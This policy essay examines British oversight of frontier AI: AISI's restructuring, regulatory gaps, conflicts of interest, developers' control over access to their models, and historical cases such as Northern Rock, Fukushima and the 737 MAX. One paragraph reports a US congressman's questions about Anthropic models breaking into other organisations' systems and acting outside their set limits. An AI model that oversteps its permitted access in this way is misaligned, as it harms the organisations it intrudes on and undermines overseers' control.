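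Others objected to the disruption more than to the final structure. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Raconteur cited industry estimates that the change could use up six months. Specialists who can test frontier models have well-paid alternatives, so a loss of staff would harm AISI more than most government units. Even supporters expected the benefits to come later. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that supporters hoped the structure could eventually join up technology policy across government.

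The change mostly concentrated authority over AISI, which remained a single unit and moved closer to the prime minister. The government scattered the policy areas around it, including online safety and support for new technologies. The July 2026 changes are therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of reorganising than about the independence of scrutiny. The move did not silence AISI, which was testing the newest models in October and wrote its bleak letter in November. But it now works beside a Taskforce whose remit is growth and better public services, and the prime minister put it there without asking Parliament.

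### Thirteen regulators and a gap

Britain also has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch on AI, but none that deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The government chose this arrangement deliberately. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Narayan used the same phrase in the Commons in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. Regulation at the point of use checks what a bank, hospital or social network does with a model, but largely leaves out how the developer built it.

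Three of the regulators gave evidence in February 2026 to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published the uncorrected transcript as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, could not immediately think of an AI harm that fell outside all three regulators' remits. He then described chatbots and image generators as new activities that did not fall squarely within the online safety rules he worked on. Remits that seem to cover every harm can therefore leave gaps when new products appear.

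Resources differ greatly among the regulators. Ofcom has around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, described as a 35 per cent cut. When regulators divide tasks, the scrutiny a harm gets depends on the resources of the responsible body, however serious the harm is. Stephenson also said social security was less well regulated. The tax authority tried to detect people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, and 63 per cent of those it identified had not left for good.

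When regulators' duties overlap, one may catch a breach that another misses. Ofcom's investigation of the social network X over its chatbot, Grok, covers whether the company took proper account of users' privacy, which is chiefly the data protection regulator's subject. But companies can also exploit overlap. Computer Weekly reported that Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner, wanted regulators to be able to share information and carry out compulsory audits so that technology companies could not engage in "forum shopping" or play one regulator off against another.

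Four regulators have met in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum since 2020. The witnesses in February preferred a stronger coordinating body to a single AI regulator because each regulator knows its own field. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, compared AI to pharmaceuticals, which she said no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. Breeze told the committee that the choice depended on whether AI was more like electricity, which countries regulate through its uses, or more like a medicine.

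Both comparisons can be right about different stages. A lender's biased use of a model is a matter for the regulators of lending and equality. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous before any sector adopts it, and the same flaw reaches every sector at once. None of the three witnesses' organisations can approve or forbid a new AI product. A developer can release a frontier model without any British regulator's permission, so better coordination among the 13 regulators would not fill that gap.

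### Whether anybody answers

Giving a duty to one minister rather than three should make ministerial responsibility work better, but it does not guarantee clear leadership. In October 2026 Onwurah said that the technology department's abolition had "only highlighted" concerns about who was responsible for the digital transformation of government, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*. Her committee had already pressed for clearer leadership in June, when a single department still held the task. The government could not produce annual figures for departments' spending on digital transformation, and its reply did not take up a proposal for one senior official to lead the work.

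A minister with sole responsibility can also let others take the blame. Prospect's *The forced removals of senior civil servants* describes four cases between 2020 and 2026 in which a department's top official left after ministers were displeased, while the ministers stayed, at least for a time. It concludes that ministerial responsibility has broken down in practice. Four departures do not establish a general breakdown, since ministers still resign over failures, but they do show that naming one minister in a statute does not guarantee that the minister will face consequences for neglect.

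When several ministers share a duty, the prime minister remains responsible for all of them and faces MPs' questions every week. That gives Parliament somebody to blame, but someone who answers for the whole government can easily change the subject. Sharing a duty weakens accountability when the boundaries between ministers' roles are vague and no minister leads.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Sharing a power may also change how willing each overseer is to use it. The German sociologist Andreas Diekmann described the problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose several overseers can each stop a dangerous release. If anyone acts, every overseer gains a benefit *b*, such as avoiding a disaster. Whoever acts also suffers a loss *c*, perhaps a lawsuit from the developer or a quarrel with the prime minister. The benefit exceeds the loss, so a sole overseer always acts, but overseers who share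 the power would each rather someone else did.

Suppose also that the *n* holders cannot agree in advance who will act, and that each waits with the same probability *q*. Their behaviour is stable only if acting and waiting are equally attractive. Acting always brings *b* − *c*. Waiting brings *b* unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. So:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), which gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*

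The chance that all *n* holders wait is *q*ⁿ, which equals (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If the cost is 0.3 of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 0.09 for two holders, 0.16 for three and 0.27 for thirteen, and it approaches 0.3 as more join. Each new holder adds another possible volunteer but makes all the others less likely to act, and the second effect is larger.

The American political scientist Martin Landau had reached the opposite conclusion in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Reformers wanted to remove duplication from government because it looked wasteful. Landau replied that engineers duplicate important parts on purpose, so that the system can survive if one fails. The same reasoning favoured a commission whose members can each act alone, because if each fails independently with probability 0.3, the chance that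 all *n* members fail is 0.3ⁿ.

| Holders | Chance that each acts, volunteer's dilemma | Chance that nobody acts, volunteer's dilemma | Chance that nobody acts, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 0.10 | 0.27 | about 1 in 6 million |

The two calculations differ over whether the holder of a duty behaves differently because others could do the job. Landau's reasoning applies to failures of ability. A team without a biologist will miss a biological danger however many other teams exist, but a second team may include a biologist. Diekmann's reasoning applies to failures of will, where an overseer knows about the danger and hopes that somebody else will confront the developer. An AI overseer could fail in either way, so it is better to duplicate the tests than the duty to act on them.

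Experiments suggest that the volunteer's dilemma exaggerates the harm. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game for money in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but rounds with no volunteer also became rarer, which contradicts the theory. Ministers have more at stake than participants in an experiment and know each other much better, so the result may not apply exactly to them.

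Ministers can also coordinate by talking to each other. The same game has stable outcomes in which one holder of the duty always acts and the rest rely on it. Naming a lead minister selects one of these outcomes in advance. Parliament could keep some duplication by letting a second body act if the lead has not decided within a month, though the lead might then start to rely on that body.

In the table, a sole holder always acts, but only because acting is assumed to be worthwhile. A single minister who has staked a career on attracting AI companies may find that it isn't, and would then never act. Protected tenure makes acting more worthwhile, because an officer whom nobody can dismiss risks less by quarrelling with the government. It also helps when several people share the duty. If protection cut the ratio of cost to benefit from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance that three holders all wait would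 fall from 0.16 to 0.03.

### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank in Newcastle, tested Britain's system of shared duties when it ran out of money. Since 1997, three bodies had divided the work of protecting the financial system under a written agreement. The Financial Services Authority supervised individual banks, the Bank of England watched over the system as a whole, and the Treasury was responsible for the legal framework and any use of public money. A standing committee brought the three together, so the arrangement combined divided tasks with a coordinating committee, in the terms used above.

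Northern Rock borrowed most of its funds on financial markets instead of taking them from savers. In August 2007 lending in those markets largely stopped. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and customers began to queue outside its branches the next morning. The run continued until 17 September, when the chancellor, Alistair Darling, promised that the government would guarantee the bank's deposits.

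In *The run on the Rock*, published in January 2008, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the Financial Services Authority had failed to supervise Northern Rock properly, even though supervision was its task alone. The Authority's own auditors later confirmed much of this. Its staff had allowed three years between full assessments of the bank, the longest interval available. The Authority had a clear duty and performed it badly, and there was no second supervisor to notice, which is the danger Landau described.

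The committee found that all three bodies shared the other failure. Their senior officials had not prepared a deposit guarantee in advance, so savers heard about the emergency support without the one promise that could calm them. Knowledge and powers were divided among the institutions. The Bank of England had warned in general terms that spring about banks' growing reliance on market borrowing, but it did not supervise Northern Rock, and only the Treasury could pledge public money. The committee wanted a new head of financial stability at the Bank, so that someone would clearly be in charge.

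Accountability followed the same pattern. MPs could say exactly who had neglected supervision, because the agreement assigned it to one body. They found it harder to say who was responsible for the missing guarantee, because three sets of officials shared the blame.

Parliament later abolished the Financial Services Authority, and the Bank of England took over supervising banks' financial soundness in 2013. Ministers kept control of public money, and the 2012 Act that made the change lets the chancellor direct the Bank in some crises that put public funds at risk. An AI statute could divide duties similarly, with one body inspecting developers and a minister taking the emergency decisions that only a government can carry out. But Northern Rock is only one case, and a single supervisor with full powers might also have misjudged a fast-growing bank that looked profitable.

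### The case for ministers

Alistair Darling, as Chancellor, ended the run on Northern Rock because he could commit the state's money. An independent statutory officer could have published an excellent report on the bank's funding without stopping the run. An AI emergency might likewise require help from the police, the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the US government, and ministers can call on all of them.

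Ministers may lack legal power over AI developers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and depends on fragile voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Ministers can at least ask Parliament for new powers, which several proposed bills would grant, while a statutory officer has to work with the powers already in the statute.

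Voters can also remove ministers, which is the main reason for letting ministers decide how much risk is acceptable. This control is weak, since a general election covers taxes, hospitals and much else, and few people will base their vote on how the government handled one AI model. Still, a government that permitted a disaster would have to face an election.

Ministers can also weigh safety against other aims. An officer whose only task is to find dangers may ignore the harm caused by delays, such as a late medicine or a lost factory, because it falls on other people. Several ministers bring different concerns, and a culture secretary worried about children may notice a problem that a business secretary would prefer to overlook. But under the convention of collective responsibility, they must all defend the outcome in public, whatever they said in private. Unlike a commissioner, a minister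 who wants to publish a dissent normally has to resign.

In October 2026 the AI minister recalled in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until 1833, when it created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills (Narayan, 2026). He offered this as a precedent for state action, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and praised AISI's expertise. The precedent only partly supports giving the duties to ministers, because ministers and Parliament had passed laws for years before anyone had a duty to inspect the mills.

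A single lead minister would offer almost all of these advantages. Voters can remove that minister's government, and the minister can ask for troops or money as easily as three could. Having several ministers helps only with weighing different aims, and a cabinet committee can do that without dividing the duty to act.

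## Conflicts of interest: promoting AI and depending on developers

Ministers are entitled to weigh safety against growth, and voters can judge them on the result. But a minister who promotes AI has a conflict of interest when they also control the people who assess its safety, because a bad finding makes promotion harder. Developers can also put pressure on those people, because they hold the models, the records and most of the well-paid jobs in the field. Protected tenure removes neither pressure, since an officer whom nobody can dismiss might still spend ten years working inside a ministry that promotes AI or asking companies for models they are free to withhold.

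### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Until 2012 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inspected Japan's nuclear power stations. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's regulatory and promotional jobs, so an inspector's next job might be to help the industry expand. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body in the Cabinet Office, was supposed to check the agency's work.

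On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and knocked out most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Its July 2012 report called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The nuclear safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site's ground level could cut off all power. It also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk, but gave the company no specific instructions.

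The agency also did the ministry's promotional work. In 2007 it asked the operator of the Hamaoka plant to arrange friendly questions at a public meeting about using plutonium fuel there. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima for General Electric, reported that TEPCO had concealed cracks in its equipment. Ministry officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public learned about the falsified records only in 2002.

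The Nuclear Safety Commission was separate from the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power, but it was no stricter than the ministry's own regulator. In the early 1990s it considered whether operators should prepare for a long power cut, decided that they need not, and asked the operators to write the justification. Both bodies relied on the operators for technical knowledge, and the Diet's commission found that the regulators lacked expertise of their own.

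Parliament replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five members and belongs to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints the members to five-year terms with the consent of both houses of parliament. A "no-return rule" bars the authority's staff from transferring to the parts of government that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions in the first five years.

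In November 2024 the new authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the rules written after the accident. The refusal may not be due to moving the regulator out of the ministry, since the new rules were also much tougher and no regulator could have treated the industry as before after three meltdowns. The case gives good evidence that a regulator inside a ministry that promotes the industry can fail badly, but weaker evidence about how much moving it out achieved. It gives no evidence about how many people should lead a regulator, because the reformers changed that at the same time.

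### Promoting and policing AI in Britain

British ministers hold a similar pair of duties for AI. Kanishka Narayan was minister for both AI and online safety when he told company founders that he wanted to share the government's "AI vision and delivery news" (Narayan, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, 2026). He still held both responsibilities four months later, when he announced new industry investments at a trade conference (The AI Summit London, *UK Minister of AI Kanishka Narayan Outlines Bold Vision*, 2026). That June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, then turned immediately to the government's £1.6 billion for British AI (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

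The two aims also appear together in single documents. In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in British computing infrastructure and closer technical work with AISI. A minister negotiating over a data centre has a reason to hope that testers find nothing embarrassing to OpenAI, even though nothing in such a deal requires them to be lenient. Ministers have also described AISI's work in terms of growth. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said the institute worked with government experts to "ensure AI technology delivers on its potential for UK growth".

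Moving AISI to the Cabinet Office did not separate promoting AI from managing its risks, because the prime minister wants to do both. In November 2026 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI published its bleak letter that afternoon because he had asked it to. A prime minister about to announce a large American investment might not have asked.

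Individuals can have the same conflict. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to be resolved by Clifford stepping aside from particular decisions. ARIA does not oversee developers, so his influence over scrutiny of them is at most indirect. His influence would grow if AISI and ARIA planned research together, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes.

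Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI itself to support British companies that test and certify AI, an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would help new firms become trusted suppliers and help set the standards they must meet. Promoting these companies creates a milder conflict than promoting the developers, since firms that sell tests may gain from strict rules. But AISI would find it awkward to announce that a British testing company it had helped was incompetent.

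### Why a promoter might want safe products

One argument for letting an industry's promoter also regulate it is that the promoter has strong reasons to want safe products. Japan's industry ministry lost far more from the Fukushima accident than strict inspection would have cost it. By September 2013 every reactor in the country had stopped, and none ran again until August 2015. A ministry that works with companies every day also knows their products and people, which an outsider may take years to learn.

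British ministers have sometimes behaved as they would if this reply were right. Narayan told Reuters that the government could legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He told a committee chair in September 2026 that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety of the British people (Narayan 2026). Burnham has seemed more worried about AI than most heads of government, and AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Nobody has shown that a minister made AISI soften a finding.

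The weakness of the reply is that a minister may leave office long before poor inspection leads to a disaster. If poor inspection creates a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year, a minister who stays for two years has a 96 per cent chance of leaving before one happens, but the chance of a disaster over thirty years is about 45 per cent. The minister's short-term interest is in announcing investment, even though the industry needs safety in the long term. The reply works better for faults that customers notice within weeks, such as a chatbot inventing refund policies, because the minister is still in office to take the blame.

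The business department, which promotes AI, can share its knowledge of the industry with inspectors who work elsewhere. It can also argue in public that a finding is wrong. It can do both without managing the inspectors' careers.

### AISI's resources and its dependence on developers

AISI is the best-resourced public tester of frontier models. Besides its annual budget of about £66 million, it received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The Mint column argues that AISI has no commercial conflicts of interest, which is fair in the sense that AISI has nothing to sell, but AISI depends on developers for staff, information and access.

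Many of AISI's technical staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and took a pay cut to join. AISI could hardly test frontier models without such people, because they know how models work and where companies might take shortcuts. But they also have friends at the companies and might want to go back.

AISI cooperates with developers. Its testers tell a company about the problems they find, the company tries to fix them, and the testers check again. This probably makes models safer sooner than a public accusation would. But AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and testers who need access to a company's next model have a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

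Developers also control what happens after a finding. Executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a committee of MPs that they would respond if AISI or the intelligence agencies warned them about a dangerous model. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Anthropic itself would decide whether the evidence met that standard. OpenAI's representative said it could not always stop a model that was running on somebody else's computers.

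Members of the US Congress have the same difficulty with information. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked Anthropic in August 2026 about incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In his second letter, he complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for or told him how many times in a year a model used inside the company had acted outside the limits set for it (Office of Congressman Casar, 2026). Even a full reply would have been hard to check, because it would have come from Anthropic's own records.

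### The decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations had received access. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

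Anthropic has published details of who could use Mythos 5.1 but has not published a reason for leaving AISI out. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable, while Mythos was available only through "trusted access programs". The technology site tbreak reported from the announcement that a set of American organisations had this access, and that Anthropic was working with the US government to widen it. Anthropic did not reply to ITPro and, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, gave AISI no explanation either.

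AISI's account is equally brief. Its September letter repeated what Anthropic had said about organisations outside the United States, and added that AISI was in "daily conversation" with developers, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test their models (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Neither AISI nor the spokesperson criticised Anthropic, as one would expect if AISI wanted access to the next model.

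A rule that only Americans could use Mythos 5.1 does not fully explain the decision, because testing a model before release differs from using it afterwards. AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, which was also restricted to vetted organisations, according to Quartz (2026). But on 12 June the US government then banned everyone who was not an American national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies. It lifted the ban less than three weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The ban gave Anthropic good reason to be cautious about showing the next version to foreigners.

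It is unclear whether the White House asked for AISI to be excluded. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the exclusion to the White House's request that developers hold models back from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request to models released three weeks later, on 22 September. He also cites an American official who told Politico that the policy covered "every new frontier model", but AISI's test of Astra does not fit that claim. Anthropic may have chosen freely, guessed what the administration wanted or followed an instruction.

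AISI regained access 17 days after the request became public, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, though ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to models other than Mythos 5.1. Narayan had lobbied Washington, and he said a gathering of AI executives hosted by King Charles in Scotland had helped. A statutory officer with a ten-year term would also have lost access in September, and might have had less help regaining it in October, since a minister can ask favours of another government more easily than an independent inspector can. But the minister who has to stay on good terms with the developers and the White House would also have to act on a bad test result.

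### The Boeing 737 MAX

An overseer that lacks staff may let the company do part of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated work to employees of aircraft makers, who stay on the makers' payroll while acting for the regulator. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the transportation department's inspector general. A few dozen FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

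The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the airflow. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but the officials who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

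The House of Representatives' transportation committee found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about a worrying simulator test but did not report it to the agency. In the 2012 test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and called the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

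The duty to promote the industry was less of a problem at the FAA than in Japan, because Congress had removed it from the agency's mission in 1996. Protecting the FAA administrator from dismissal would not have helped much either, because the administrator would still have depended on someone at Boeing to disclose the simulator test.

Regulators have practical reasons to delegate. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An AI overseer could not repeat every test that OpenAI runs on every version of a model, and the company's engineers understand their own systems best. But frontier developers already check their own models using staff whom no regulator has authorised, so the formal safeguards are weaker than they were at Boeing. A statute could let developers run routine tests but require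 them to hand over all results, including failures, and let the overseer repeat any test without warning. It could also protect the employees who run the tests from retaliation by their managers.

### How dividing information can deter collusion

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue that having several regulators can help prevent collusion with firms. They consider a regulator who may hide damaging evidence about a firm in return for a favour, such as a well-paid job later. If two regulators each learn only part of the evidence, neither knows how much its silence is worth to the firm. A secret deal is then harder to negotiate, so deterring it costs the legislature less.

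This example simplifies their model and uses invented numbers. A developer has two damaging secrets: its model is dangerous, and its safety team opposed the release. The developer earns an extra 14 if neither secret comes out, 4 if one does, and nothing if both do. An investigation of each secret finds proof half the time. Regulators can hide proof but cannot invent it. A favour is worth only half as much to a regulator as it costs the developer, because both sides have to keep it secret. To keep regulators honest, the legislature rewards them with money or promotion for reporting proof.

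1. *One regulator investigates both secrets.* If the regulator has proof of one, silence is worth 14 − 4 = 10 to the developer. The developer could offer a favour worth up to 5 to the regulator, so the reward has to be 5. With proof of both, silence is worth 14, and the reward has to be 7.
2. *Two regulators investigate one secret each.* A regulator with proof does not know whether the other has any. If the other has none, silence is worth 10 to the developer. If the other also has proof and reports it, silence is worth only 4.
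3. *The legislature pays 5 to a regulator who alone reports proof, and nothing if both do.* An honest regulator with proof can then expect 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.
4. *A dishonest regulator has to name a price.* At a price of 4 the developer always agrees, but the favour is worth only 2 to the regulator. At a price of 10 it agrees only half the time, which is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average. Neither price beats honesty.

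| Proof found | Probability | Reward needed, one regulator | Total reward needed, two regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| One secret | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| Both secrets | 0.25 | 7 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **4.25** | **2.50** |

Dividing oversight between two regulators saves money because of the cases where both have proof. A regulator who knew the other also had proof would accept 4 to stay silent. But a regulator who doesn't know this can't offer that low price only in those cases, because a developer with more to gain from silence would also take it.

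The result depends on strong assumptions. The regulators must learn different things, keep what they learn from each other and bargain with the developer separately. The legislature must be able to keep its promises of rewards. If the two regulators in the example shared what they knew, the scheme would fail completely whenever both had proof, because together they could sell their silence for a favour worth 7 to them and would earn nothing by being honest.

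### Whether ministers meet the assumptions

Ministers in one cabinet meet few of these conditions. They sit on the same committees, which exist to let them share information. In Britain they would probably start with the same information, because AISI does the government's testing of frontier models. They also depend on the same prime minister for promotion, and a prime minister who wants a developer's investment is unlikely to promote ministers for exposing that developer.

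A developer also does not have to bargain with each minister separately. On one Saturday in November 2026, Burnham spoke to the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind to press them about risks. Developers could use the same access to lobby him, and under collective responsibility a company that persuades the prime minister has in effect persuaded the cabinet. Laffont and Martimort's result therefore does not support dividing the duty among ministers.

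The model does not support a commission either, because commissioners share files and staff. It supports two separate bodies, such as an inspector who tests models and an office that receives complaints from developers' employees, and both could have protected tenure. Regulators in different countries are even more separate, since AISI and the EU AI Office answer to different governments. The drawback of separation is that some dangers are visible only to someone who sees both kinds of evidence. At Northern Rock, the body that worried about market borrowing did not supervise the bank. The two bodies could exchange evidence after each has recorded its findings, which would keep most of the benefit of separation.

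Private testing bodies might not offer the same advantage. The American policy analyst Dean W. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers them to a central regulator, which he thinks would adapt too slowly. Under his scheme, the government would license several private bodies, and developers could choose to have one certify them in return for protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Each body would see all of a developer's evidence, and the bodies would compete for its custom, so a lenient one might attract more business. The scheme includes safeguards against this, but their effect would depend heavily on how readily the government withdrew a licence.

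### Remedies

A legal right to obtain models would reduce the dependence on developers that the Mythos 5.1 episode exposed. It would have to cover models with their safeguards removed, because AISI could test the public Fable 5.1 like any customer but could not see everything the underlying model could do. It should also cover models that a company uses only internally, as well as test logs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee rightly treats access to models and independent verification of safety claims as separate gaps, because an inspector may have the model and still lack the records or skills to check the company's claims about it.

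British law has less force over companies whose models and engineers are mostly in America. If Washington repeated its June ban, a developer could not obey both governments. Whatever the White House decided, Britain could still forbid a model's sale in the country until a British inspector had tested it. But doing so would deprive British customers of the model, and ministers would come under pressure to grant exceptions. Legal access is still the most valuable remedy, because the others protect an inspector's judgement, which helps only if the inspector has something to inspect.

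A levy could make developers pay for their own oversight, much as British nuclear operators pay most of the costs of the Office for Nuclear Regulation. If five developers shared AISI's annual budget equally, each would pay £13.2 million. The law should fix the charge so that a company cannot reduce it when it dislikes a finding. If one of the five left, the overseer would lose a fifth of its income, so it might go easy on a company that threatened to leave. An industry-funded watchdog of the kind proposed in the United States would face the same risk. Parliament could avoid it by collecting the levy for the Treasury and guaranteeing the overseer's budget separately, though taxpayers would then bear the loss if a developer left.

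An overseer that can pay above civil-service rates will more easily hire and keep people who understand frontier models. In 2002, Congress allowed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to exceed normal federal pay after it had struggled to keep its lawyers and accountants. No public body will match the salary and shares a leading developer offers. It may not need to, since AISI has hired well while paying less, but higher pay would make a later job at a developer less tempting. Ministers should not control individual salaries, because they could use them to reward agreeable staff.

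Evidence on people who move between regulators and firms is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms defending clients against the agency had on the whole been tougher in court, perhaps because winning advertised their skill. By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

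One plausible explanation is that a lawyer's court victories are public, while few people notice a generous patent decision. Testing an AI model under a non-disclosure agreement is more like examining patents, because outsiders cannot tell a careful test from a gentle one. Publishing the results and methods would let future employers see and value a tester's toughness. Publication might therefore do as much good as a ban on changing jobs, and would deter fewer recruits.

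A ban on working for developers can still help. In the example above, a favour was worth to the regulator half of what it cost to provide. If a ban cut that to a quarter, the average reward needed to keep a single regulator honest would fall from 4.25 to about 2.13, less than the reward needed for two regulators without a ban. The overseer could pay departing staff during the two-year ban so that specialists would not have to give up their income.

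The rules also have to cover people who join from industry. The dispute over Ireland's third data protection commissioner concerned somebody who had already left it. Recruits from OpenAI or Anthropic may own shares whose value depends on the company's next release. The overseer could require them to sell before they start or, if a private firm's shares are hard to sell, to stay out of cases about that firm. Japan's no-return rule suggests that inspectors should also be barred from moving to the department that tries to attract AI investment, where promotion might depend on having caused no trouble.

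## What United States law allows

Many of the remedies for capture and dependence could work in the United States much as they would in Britain, but the U.S. Constitution makes it harder to protect an overseer from dismissal because it limits what Congress may do. In the leading case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that Congress had violated the separation of powers by protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal. The FTC enforces consumer and competition law, and its statute allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

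An AI overseer that wrote rules for developers, or sued them for breaking the rules, would have much the same powers as the FTC, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will. The leaders of an overseer that only investigated and reported to Congress might still have protected tenure. The cases behind this distinction also bear on the choice between one officer and several, because before *Slaughter* the Court was more hostile to protecting the tenure of a single director than that of a commission's members.

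### The postmaster and the commissioner

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Apart from impeachment, it has no rule for dismissing officials. In the first Congress, in 1789, some members thought the Senate had to agree to dismissals, and others thought Congress could choose a rule for each post. James Madison replied that dismissal was part of the executive power, which Congress could not reduce. His side persuaded the House to delete a clause that allowed the president to remove the secretary of foreign affairs, because granting the power would have implied that Congress could withhold it.

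In 1920 President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for back pay and lost. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone and has to act through subordinates, so he must be free to dismiss anyone for whom he can no longer take responsibility.

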